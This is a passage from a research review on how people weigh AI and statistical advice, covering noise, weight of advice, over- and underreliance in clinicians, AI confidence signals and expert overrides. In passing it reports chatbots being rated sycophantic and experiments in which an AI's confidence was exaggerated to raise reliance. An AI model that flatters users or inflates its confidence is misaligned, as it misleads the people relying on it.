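| Random weights, same for everyone | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Best weights | .25 | .40 | .30 |

*Correlations with job performance, from Yu and Kuncel. Numbers of candidates are in brackets.*

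Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate beat the experts in 77% of simulations at Company A and in all simulations for both Company B samples. At Company B, the experts did about as well as weights that changed at random for each candidate, a result Yu and Kuncel find troubling.

That second comparison is weaker evidence against the experts than it looks. Redrawing the weights for each candidate halved the correlation, but with standardized ratings the loss should have been at most about 13%. The loss was probably larger because the weights multiplied raw ratings well above zero, so a candidate who happened to draw large weights scored highly whatever the ratings were. Experts don't make that mistake. The experts' figures also pool 79 assessors with about 11 candidates each. If each assessor weighed the evidence consistently but differently from the others, that would also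 lower the pooled correlation.

In Goldberg's data, perfect consistency raised the typical psychologist's accuracy by only .03, while the best weights would have added another .15. These results don't support treating Yu and Kuncel's conclusion, that consistency matters more than the weights themselves, as a general rule.

### Noise in forecasting

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) measured noise without a list of cues. Their model, in *Bias, Information, Noise*, splits forecasting error into three parts. Bias is a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how much a forecaster's reading of the evidence varies with what determines the outcome, and noise is the rest of the variation in that reading.

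Suppose people forecast whether two coin tosses will both be heads. Someone who sees the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation is informative. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first will give the same two answers just as often, but the variation is noise.

They applied the model to a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, using forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. Some forecasters received training in probability, some worked in teams, and the top 2% each year became "superforecasters", who worked together. Removing all noise would have cut the comparison groups' Brier scores by about half, roughly twice the benefit of removing bias. According to the model, less noise accounted for:

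- almost 90% of the benefit of training people who worked alone
- about 60% of the benefit of putting untrained people in teams
- half of the gap between untrained individuals and superforecasters

The training result is striking because the training was designed to reduce bias. But noise in this model is broader than inconsistency. The person who watches the wrong coin applies the same rule every time, yet this model counts the error as noise, while the lens model would count it as bad matching. The estimates also describe groups, so steady differences between forecasters can count as noise. Satopää and colleagues therefore give good evidence that irrelevant variation makes forecasts less accurate, but weaker evidence that people weight the same evidence differently from one occasion to the next.

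### What AI advice does to consistency

Advice can make a judge steadier or more erratic, depending on how much its weight varies. Suppose a judge makes a first estimate and then moves a fraction w of the way to the AI's. Let n be the standard deviation of the noise in the first estimates, D the typical gap between the AI's estimate and the judge's (the root of the average squared gap), and s the standard deviation of w. If w varies for reasons unrelated to the case, the variance of the noise in the final answers is

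(1 − w)² n² + s² D²

using the average value of w. The first term is the steadying effect, since the AI's number replaces part of a noisy estimate. The second is new noise, which grows with disagreement.

Suppose the first estimates have a noise of 10 percentage points and typically differ from the AI's number by 20 points. A judge who always moves 40% of the way toward the AI's number reduces the noise to 6 points. A judge who accepts the AI's number in 40% of cases, chosen arbitrarily, and ignores it in the rest gives it the same average weight, but the noise rises to 11.5 points, which is more than with no advice. This matters for yes-or-no decisions, because a radiologist who disagrees with the AI about a fracture can't move 40% of the way.

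The AI's own judgments can be very consistent. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), researchers had the language model Gemma 4 rate the same discussion messages in three runs, and the ratings agreed closely. Earlier research summarized in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* found that language models often label text more consistently than people do. A chatbot's advice may be less consistent in practice, because it can depend on what the user asks and how the conversation goes.

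The weight people give to advice seems to vary. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews findings that people often discount advice far from their first judgment, although clinicians have also moved towards an algorithm's estimate despite strong disagreement. Discounting distant advice by a stable rule is consistent, and it limits any new noise because the advice gets little weight where the gap is large. The forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* found signs of the opposite pattern. It measured the weight on advice with a regression and with a simple average, and the two figures would have been close if everyone had always moved the same fraction of the way towards the advice. The regression figure was higher, which suggests that people moved a larger fraction of the way when the gap was larger, or that the people with the largest gaps moved the largest fraction.

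These findings can't show whether advice makes people more consistent overall. To test that directly, researchers would have people judge the same cases twice with advice and twice without it, keeping the advice for each case identical both times.

### Steady but wrong

Making judges more consistent doesn't necessarily make them accurate. Among Goldberg's 29 psychologists, R_s was unrelated to accuracy. The models of their judgments removed all inconsistency, yet the models' accuracy still ranged from .16 to .43. Goldberg also quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about a cue, a model of their judgments will keep it.

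AI advice also moves everyone who uses the same system towards the same mistakes. Suppose judges have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the AI's errors are just as large and independent of theirs, and every judge moves 40% of the way to the AI's answer. The standard deviation of each judge's errors falls to 7.2 points, but the errors of any two judges now have a correlation of .31.

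| Number of judges averaged | Error without advice | Error with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

*Calculated from the example. Errors are standard deviations in percentage points.*

With more than four judges, the group does better if nobody sees the advice. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging of forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise, so it helps less once the judges share the AI's errors. The example exaggerates the loss from showing everyone the advice if the judges' errors already overlap, as they usually would when people read the same scan.

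The judges may not notice the problem. In every task tested in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people became more confident after consulting panels of three AI advisers. Two radiologists who each consult the same AI before reading a scan may also be surer of their answers, but the second reading is then a weaker check on the first.

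## When trust does not track the quality of the advice

A judge who weights an AI's advice consistently can still misplace trust in it. The judge may give the advice too much or too little weight on average, or may follow it in the wrong cases, accepting the AI's mistakes and rejecting its corrections. Telling radiologists to trust an accurate AI more may improve how much weight they give its advice on average, but it doesn't help them recognise which of its readings are wrong.

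### The best average weight

Researchers usually measure reliance on a numerical estimate by weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the gap between the two. For example, a radiologist puts the probability of a fracture at 40%, then revises it to 56% after seeing the AI's estimate of 72%. The radiologist has moved 16 of the 32 percentage points, so the weight is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the radiologist ignored the AI and 1 if they copied its estimate.

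The best weight depends on how large the judge's and the AI's errors are and how closely they are related. Suppose neither is biased. Their errors have standard deviations σ_H and σ_A and a covariance of c. If the judge always gives the AI a weight of w, the average squared error of the final estimates is

(1 − w)² σ_H² + w² σ_A² + 2w(1 − w)c

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that minimises this error:

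w = (σ_H² − c) / (σ_H² + σ_A² − 2c)

If the judge and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight to give the AI's advice is .5, however correlated their errors are. The correlation then affects only how much averaging improves the judge's accuracy.

Suppose a radiologist's errors in measuring tumours have a standard deviation of 2 mm and the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 1 mm. If the errors are independent, the best weight on the AI is 4 / (4 + 1) = .8. If their correlation is .5, their covariance c is .5 × 2 × 1 = 1 and the best weight is (4 − 1) / (4 + 1 − 2) = 1, which means the radiologist should copy the AI's measurement.

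| Weight on the AI | Independent errors | Errors correlated at .5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (radiologist alone) | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| .39 | 1.64 | 2.12 |
| .5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| .8 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 1 (AI alone) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Average squared errors in square millimetres, calculated from the example.*

In both columns, averaging the two measurements equally is worse than using the AI alone. The radiologist must give the AI a weight of more than .6 to do better than the AI alone when the errors are independent, and no weight achieves this when they are correlated.

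### How much weight people give advice

People tend to give advice less weight than their own opinion, which Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) call egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 17,296 people and found an average weight of .39 (second row of the table). The weight rose with the adviser's apparent quality, from .32 when the description of the adviser suggested low-quality advice to .37 when it was neutral and .48 when it suggested high quality. Even when the description suggested high quality, people on average kept slightly more than half of the weight on their own estimate.

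The true average may be lower than .39. Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and studies typically count a move away from the advice as zero instead of as a negative weight. But a low weight isn't always a mistake. The researchers could establish how accurate the advice was for only 35% of the effect sizes, so the meta-analysis can't show how far people were from the best weight.

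Discounting advice can do more harm when it comes from an AI that is much more accurate than the judge. If the judge and the adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, giving the advice a weight of .39 produces an average squared error only 5% above the minimum. In the tumour example, where the AI is much more accurate, the same weight produces about twice the minimum error.

Discounting has several possible causes. According to Yaniv and Kleinberger, people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's, and they worry more about an average adviser's bad advice than they value the good advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* adds anchoring, in which people stay too close to their first estimate because they started from it. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to high confidence in one's first judgment combined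 with little trust in the advice.

People may also give advice the wrong weight because they don't know how accurate the adviser is. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. In two experiments, 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw the answer and confidence of one of seven simulated advisers, gave a final answer, and then learned the correct direction. The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so the right average weight for their advice was about .5, but people gave it .36. In the second experiment, the researchers also told participants how accurate they and each adviser were. The average weight was .35, and people came no closer to the best use of advice overall.

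The loss was largest with the best adviser, as expected from the arithmetic. When the adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, advice raised accuracy by 16 points in the first experiment, but participants still finished 6 points below the adviser and 12 below a statistical model that made the best use of the same information. They noticed that this adviser was better than they were but still gave its advice a weight below .5. With advisers about as accurate as themselves, participants outperformed both their own first answers and the adviser. There may be less room for this improvement with real AI advice, because a real AI's errors probably overlap more with a person's than a simulated adviser's do.

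Discounting advice matters more when there are several advisers. Yaniv (2012) notes that people give outside opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If the judge and the advisers are equally accurate and all their errors are independent, the best total weights are .67, .80 and .89. A panel of AIs that make the same mistakes should get less weight than this.

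An average weight can also hide opposite errors. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which people judged whether news stories were true with help from an AI that was more accurate than they were. Most people gave the AI too little weight, while a minority gave it too much. A message urging everyone to trust the AI more would help most of these people but worsen the judgments of the rest. In simulations where people also saw earlier users' judgments, relying too much on a weak AI did more damage than relying too little on a strong one.

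### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers disagree about whether people discount advice more when it comes from a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to the future predictions of a statistical algorithm or a human. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

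*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion. Across six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included estimates about an image and forecasts of songs' popularity and of romantic attraction. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professional forecasters, who relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

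These findings are compatible. The aversion appeared after people watched an algorithm make mistakes, while the appreciation experiments changed who people thought the advice came from. People may start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it when they see one make an error they would forgive in a person.

Neither result shows whether people give an algorithm's advice the right weight. Suppose people show algorithm appreciation by giving a weight of .45 to an AI's advice and .35 to the same advice from a person. They underuse the AI if the best weight on its advice is .8 and overuse it if the best weight is .2. To tell which is happening, researchers need to know how accurate the judge and the AI are and how their errors are related.

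Studies of recent AI systems also find that people's attitudes to advice don't always match their behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants make a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. People rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups. The experiment shows that people can rate an adviser as more trustworthy without being more influenced by it. It can't show whether they should have followed the advice, because a donation decision has no correct answer.

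Aversion can also take the form of caution. In two experiments, *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* found that people took longer to evaluate advice from an AI than from a human. A model of their response times suggested that they wanted more evidence before agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. In one of the experiments, they also agreed with the AI less often on difficult cases.

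Language models may have a similar attitude to advice they evaluate. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) asked models to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms for various tasks. Every model rated the human experts higher, by 5 to 31 points, and the gap was smaller for larger models. The models included Claude 3 and Llama 3, which are now old. Stated ratings also may not predict how a model would weigh advice in practice.

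### Telling good advice from bad

When a judge and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no decision, the judge must choose one answer or the other. If nothing distinguishes one disagreement from the next, the best policy is to always side with whichever of the two is more accurate overall. To do better than both, the judge must rely on the AI selectively, siding with it in the disagreements where it is more likely to be right.

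In the earlier formula from *Beyond AI advice*, HR is how often people accept advice that would correct a mistake, and FAR is how often they accept advice that would cause one. A low HR is underreliance, a high FAR is overreliance, and the same person can have both.

Suppose the human alone is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, their errors are independent, HR is .50 and FAR is .30. The advised human's accuracy then has three parts:

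- Both are right in .70 × .80 = .560 of cases.
- The human is right, the AI is wrong and the human rejects the advice in .70 × .20 × .70 = .098.
- The human is wrong, the AI is right and the human adopts the advice in .30 × .80 × .50 = .120.

Overall accuracy with advice is .778, which is better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone. The advice turns 12% of all decisions from wrong to right and 4.2% from right to wrong. If the human followed the advice only when it was right, accuracy would be .94. If the human and the AI shared more of their mistakes, so that both were wrong in 12% of cases instead of 6%, accuracy would fall to .766 and the maximum to .88.

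If the AI's errors were independent of the human's, the AI could correct the human in 24% of cases and mislead them in 14%. Advice would therefore raise accuracy even if the human adopted only half of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice.

Signal detection theory, a method for separating a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes, gives separate measures of the two errors. With z as the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve,

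d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Here d′ measures how well someone discriminates between right and wrong advice. The symbol c, which earlier stood for a covariance, now measures bias and is positive when someone tends to reject advice. In the example, d′ is .52 and c is .26. If the human's d′ stayed the same but their willingness to follow the AI became optimal, HR would rise to .90 and FAR to .78, and accuracy would be .807, barely above the AI's .80. Correcting the general level of trust recovers most of what the AI alone would offer, but doing substantially better than the AI requires better discrimination.

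*Beyond AI advice* estimated these quantities from more than 41,000 decisions in ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the human's first answer was wrong, but people adopted the advice in only 34% of these. In 13% of cases, the reverse was true, and people kept their own answer in 80% of these. At these average rates, advice improved accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. Following the AI at every disagreement would have improved it by 8 points, and always picking whichever answer was right would have improved it by 21 points.

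Which error matters more depends on the task. On the hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so people could have gained a lot by following it more often. On the sentiment of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people's general readiness to take advice was already close to neutral. More trust would not have helped there, and only better discrimination between good and bad advice could have produced a large gain. Explanations of the AI's output did not clearly improve discrimination or make people more willing to take advice across the datasets that included them.

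### Overreliance and underreliance among professionals

Professional training doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays each, six with accurate diagnostic advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

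Both radiologists and other physicians made far more correct diagnoses with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice. 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians were wrong both times they received inaccurate advice. Radiologists expressed algorithm aversion by rating the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the supposed source had no significant effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses.

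The experiment is better evidence that physicians fail to catch wrong advice than that the advice misleads them. No group diagnosed the X-rays without advice, so some physicians might have made the same mistakes alone. Each physician saw only two cases with inaccurate advice. Someone who ignored the advice, and who would miss half of such cases unaided, would still get both wrong a quarter of the time. Two cases per person are also too few to reliably identify which physicians are especially susceptible to wrong advice.

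*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite problem among dermatologists. The study asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then showed them an AI's rating and let them revise their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate. Their own unaided accuracy was 63%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 10% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point after they saw the AI's ratings.

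| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (86%) |

*Cases in which the dermatologist and the AI disagreed, from Küper and colleagues.*

These dermatologists resisted nearly all advice, so their high rate of resisting wrong advice doesn't show good judgment. They switched to the AI's answer in 14% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong, a slightly higher rate than in the cases where they were wrong and it was right. Their accuracy still rose because the second kind of case was more than twice as common.

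The comparison between 14% and 10% is not strong evidence that the dermatologists chose badly. Küper and colleagues counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, so an answer could go from right to wrong just because a dermatologist became less certain. Across all cases, including those where they already agreed with the AI, the dermatologists moved slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice. The researchers also chose the AI's mistakes at random, regardless of difficulty, whereas a real system's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

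Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI were more likely to follow its advice, both when it was right and when it was wrong. We would expect this if they trusted the AI more in general but were no better at telling good advice from bad. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, but their improvement in accuracy did not differ significantly from that of their junior colleagues.

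The timing of the advice may partly explain why one study found overreliance and the other underreliance. The physicians saw the advice together with the X-ray, so it could shape what they looked for. The dermatologists answered before seeing the advice and may have been reluctant to change their answer. The tasks and measures also differed, so a proper test would vary the timing within one experiment. If timing matters, the low adoption rates in studies that collect a first answer may understate how much people rely on advice that appears with the case.

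### The AI's confidence as a guide

To choose which advice to follow, people need something that differs between the AI's right and wrong answers. The AI's reported confidence could serve this purpose, and developers often try to calibrate it so that, for example, the AI is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. But a calibrated AI can still report the same confidence for right and wrong answers. If it is right on 80% of scans and reports 80% confidence on every one, its confidence can't help a radiologist find the mistakes.

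A useful property of an AI adviser is metacognitive sensitivity, the degree to which the AI is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) measure it with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of .5 means that confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

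In the simplest version of their model, the AI's overall accuracy is p_AI and the human has the same chance of being right, p_H, in every case. The best policy is to follow the AI only when its confidence implies a higher chance than that. Accuracy is then

p_H [p_AI Φ(r) + (1 − p_AI) Φ(r + d)] + p_AI [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [logit(p_H) − logit(p_AI)] / d − d/2

The gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers is d, measured in standard deviations on the logit scale, where the logit of p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The human sets aside a share Φ(r) of the AI's right answers and a share Φ(r + d) of its wrong answers, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

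A less accurate AI can be the better adviser if its confidence is more informative. With an AI that is 80% accurate but has uninformative confidence, the human who is right 70% of the time can reach 80% at best, by always following it. Suppose the AI is instead right only 75% of the time, but its confidence has an AUC of .85 (a d of about 1.47). The human sets aside 18% of its right answers and 71% of its wrong ones, relies on their own judgment in those cases, and is right 83% of the time overall.

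Li and Steyvers tested this idea with 110 people who judged which of four colours was most common in a moving field of dots. Each person received advice from one of five simulated AIs over 100 trials and saw the correct answer after each trial.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | Human accuracy before advice | Human accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| .66 | .50 | .57 | .67 |
| .66 | .76 | .55 | .69 |
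| .66 | .89 | .53 | .73 |
| .66 | .99 | .53 | .78 |
| .55 | .99 | .57 | .78 |

*Average results from Li and Steyvers.*

An AI that was right only 55% of the time, but was nearly always more confident when right, helped people more than AIs that were right 66% of the time but had less informative confidence. People using it did far better than they or the AI did alone. This is good evidence that people can use an AI's confidence to decide when to rely on it, if the signal is clear and they have plenty of feedback. However, this AI was an extreme case, with an AUC (a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) of .99. Among the older language models that Li and Steyvers examined on one reading-comprehension test, accuracy and AUC correlated at .84, so developers may seldom have to choose between accuracy and informative confidence.

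People often misread less obvious signals of quality, such as an AI's stated confidence. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes experiments by Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues on four tasks, including identifying art periods and detecting sarcasm. People tended to ignore the AI when it reported 60% or 70% confidence, even though its advice was usually better than their own judgment. When the researchers exaggerated its confidence, for example by changing 70% to 80%, people's accuracy rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

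Exaggeration worked because the AI was better than the people it advised and they were using it too little. The exaggeration increased their overall reliance on the AI but did not help them recognise its mistakes. It could do harm if the AI were worse than its users or if they already trusted it too much.

In experiments by Zonca and colleagues, participants gave more weight to advisers who were more confident on average, even when those advisers were no more accurate. They also made too little use of changes in an adviser's confidence from one trial to the next, although those changes carry the useful information. When participants had only feedback to learn from, they could not reliably tell an adviser whose confidence tracked its accuracy from one whose confidence was uninformative. An AI can therefore gain influence by always sounding confident, while people underuse the signals from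 an AI whose confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong.

Even a person who can tell exactly when the AI is unsure still has to judge those cases well. The 83% figure depends on the human still being right on 70% of the scans where the AI was unsure, but those scans may be blurred or unusual and hard for everyone. If the human were right on only half of them, the pair's accuracy would be 77%, and the hospital would do better with the AI that was right 80% of the time, even though it gave no useful sign of when it was wrong.

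## Experts who see a model's prediction and keep the final say

Psychologists had statistical formulas that could give advice long before AI systems did. A formula might predict a psychiatric diagnosis, or whether a prisoner on parole would reoffend, from the kind of records that experts used. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared formulas with experts. The formulas were at least as accurate in every study.

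Later evidence weakened this result only slightly. In *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies, William Grove and colleagues found that combining the evidence by a fixed rule was about 10% more accurate on average than expert judgment. The rule was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Meehl put the experts' share lower, at "not more than 5 percent", in a 1996 preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

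These reviews mainly compare experts with formulas, but someone who receives AI advice sees the formula's answer and can accept or overrule it. Experts who have information that the formula doesn't use should, in principle, be able to beat it this way.

### Clinicians who saw the formula's answer

In *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical*, a 1966 review of 45 studies, the psychologist Jack Sawyer separated collecting evidence from combining it. The review includes a method called clinical synthesis, in which an expert receives a formula's prediction and weighs it with everything else known about the case. Mechanical synthesis instead enters the expert's prediction into a formula as one more input.

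Sawyer scored each method by how often it beat the others. Experts who combined interview and test data in their heads scored 26%. Experts who also saw a formula's prediction scored 50%, but a formula that used only test data scored 63%, and mechanical synthesis scored 75%. These scores are crude, because few studies tested mechanical synthesis or experts who saw a prediction, and a method's score depends on which methods it was compared with. Still, experts who get AI advice usually rank the same way, ahead of unaided experts and behind the model.

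Goldberg ran a more direct test with the psychiatric profiles described earlier. A simple rule adds three of the patient's test scores, subtracts two others and predicts psychosis if the total is 45 or more. It was right for about 70% of patients. The 29 clinicians averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%. Goldberg and Leonard Rorer then had judges practise on profiles that came with the correct diagnosis. No judge matched the rule, even after 4,000 practice judgments.

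Finally, Goldberg gave some of the judges, including all the experts, the rule's answer for each patient. They knew how accurate the rule was and could use or ignore it. According to *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 article by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, most of these judges improved modestly, but each would have done better by always following the rule.

The same article describes an experiment by Leli and Filskov on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests.

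| | Without the rule's answer | With the rule's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced clinicians | 63% | 68% |
| Experienced clinicians | 58% | 75% |
| The rule alone | 83% | 83% |

*Correct identifications in Leli and Filskov's experiment, as reported by Dawes, Faust and Meehl.*

The clinicians' improvement seemed to depend on how much they used the rule. But in both experiments they had the same test data that the rule was applied to, so they could improve on it only by spotting a pattern in the scores that it didn't capture. The results are good evidence that experts overrule an accurate formula without good reason, but weak evidence about experts who have information the formula lacks.

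People may override a good rule more often when they try harder to be accurate. In *Factors Influencing the Use of a Decision Rule in a Probabilistic Task* (1986), Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen gave people a simple rule that they knew to be right most of the time. Those who could earn money for accuracy followed the rule less often and did worse than those who could not. In a second experiment, on baseball awards, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew a moderate amount, again because they used the rule less. People can see that a rule that is right 70% of the time is wrong the other 30%, and a motivated expert will look for a way to avoid those errors.

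### The broken-leg case

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for letting experts overrule a formula. Suppose a usually accurate formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, and nobody can list in advance all the rare events that might matter.

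Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted this argument in principle. They noted that researchers can test it by giving experts both the data and the formula's conclusion and letting them overrule the formula. In the few studies that had done so, following the formula every time gave better results. The experts saw too many exceptions, so their harmful changes outnumbered their helpful ones. They wrote that experts who overruled the formula more cautiously might do better than it, but that nobody had tested this adequately.

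Whether overrides pay depends on how common real exceptions are and how well the expert recognises them. For a yes-or-no prediction, let b be the share of cases with a broken-leg fact, and h the share of those that the expert recognises. Let f be the share of ordinary cases in which the expert wrongly sees an exception. The formula is right with probability p in ordinary cases and q in exceptional ones. An override turns a right answer into a wrong one and a wrong answer into a right one, so if false exceptions are unrelated to the formula's mistakes, overrides change accuracy by

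b h (1 − 2q) − (1 − b) f (2p − 1)

The first term is the gain from real exceptions and the second is the loss from false ones. Suppose the formula is right in 80% of ordinary cases and 5% of exceptional ones, 2% of cases are exceptional, and the expert recognises 90% of those. The formula alone is right 78.5% of the time. If the expert never mistook an ordinary case for an exception, accuracy would rise to 80.1%. If the expert made that mistake in 1% of ordinary cases, accuracy would be 79.5%, and at 10% it would fall to 74.2%. The possible loss is much larger than the possible gain because ordinary cases far outnumber real exceptions.

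| Formula's accuracy in ordinary cases | 1% of cases exceptional | 2% exceptional | 10% exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 22.5% |
| 80% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 15.0% |
| 95% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 10.0% |

*Highest rate of false exceptions at which overrides still break even, calculated from the formula with h = .9 and q = .05.*

Put more simply, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides help only when the formula would have been wrong in more than half of the cases that the expert overrules. In the example, this means at least 40% of the overrides must be real exceptions. For the expert who sees false exceptions in 10% of ordinary cases, about 16% are.

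The threshold for overruling the AI changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If missing a fracture does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, changing "no fracture" to "fracture" reduces expected harm whenever the chance of a fracture is above one in 11, or about 9%. A radiologist's changes can then reduce harm overall even if many of them are wrong. However, the hospital could get much of the same benefit without anyone overruling the AI, by lowering the threshold at which it reports a fracture.

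The fact must also be missing from the formula. Meehl's formulas used only a handful of scores, so they left out almost everything else in a patient's file. An AI that uses the whole file may already account for the broken leg, in which case an expert who adjusts for it again will count it twice.

### Adjustments to sales forecasts

Exceptions are more common in business forecasting. A statistical forecast based on a product's past sales may not account for a promotion that starts next month. Paul Goodwin and Robert Fildes studied this situation in *Judgmental Forecasts of Time Series Affected by Special Events* (1999). Participants forecast sales series with occasional promotions, and some saw a statistical forecast that left out the promotions' effects.

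The statistical forecast helped under some conditions, mainly when the underlying pattern was complex, but participants never made full use of it. In ordinary periods, when the forecast was reliable, they changed it and made it worse. In promotion periods, they tended to ignore it, though it could have served as a baseline for estimating the promotion's effect. They knew exactly when the promotions were, so these errors did not come from failing to recognise exceptions.

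In 2009 Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues published the main field evidence, *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies where planners could adjust forecasts produced by software. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to bring larger improvements, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which were more often in the wrong direction.

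Some arithmetic helps to explain the pattern. Suppose the planner's information really implies that sales will differ from the statistical forecast by δ on average, and the planner adjusts by a. The average squared error then changes by

a² − 2aδ

An adjustment therefore helps if it is in the right direction and less than twice as large as it should be. If a promotion will raise expected sales from 100 to 130, an adjustment of +30 is best, +50 still helps, and +70 is worse than leaving the forecast alone. If the expert has no real information, δ is zero and any adjustment does harm, though a small one does little harm.

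Planners probably made large adjustments when they knew of something important, such as a lost customer, and small ones on a hunch, so it doesn't follow that they should have made the small ones larger. The poor record of upward adjustments suggests that planners were optimistic, and a steady bias like optimism is easier to correct than erratic judgment. This study is the best evidence in this section that people with private information can improve on a model's output. But the models were simple, and an AI that had the promotion calendar would leave planners less to add.

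### Overrides in hiring and bail

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied managers at 15 firms that hired low-skilled service workers. A job test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whom they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 15% longer, so the advice improved hiring even though managers kept the final say.

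Hoffman, Kahn and Li counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while a higher-rated one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Some applicants rated green whom managers had passed over were hired later, and they stayed longer than the applicants rated yellow who were chosen ahead of them. If managers had mainly been using private knowledge about who would stay, the yellow applicants should have stayed longer. The evidence is not conclusive, because managers who make many exceptions may differ in other ways and length of stay is only one measure of a good hire.

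Bail decisions are harder to evaluate because researchers can observe misconduct, such as failing to appear in court, only among defendants whom the judge released before trial. In their 2023 working paper *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang dealt with this by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Since judges see similar defendants but release different shares of them, the researchers could estimate how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share as each judge.

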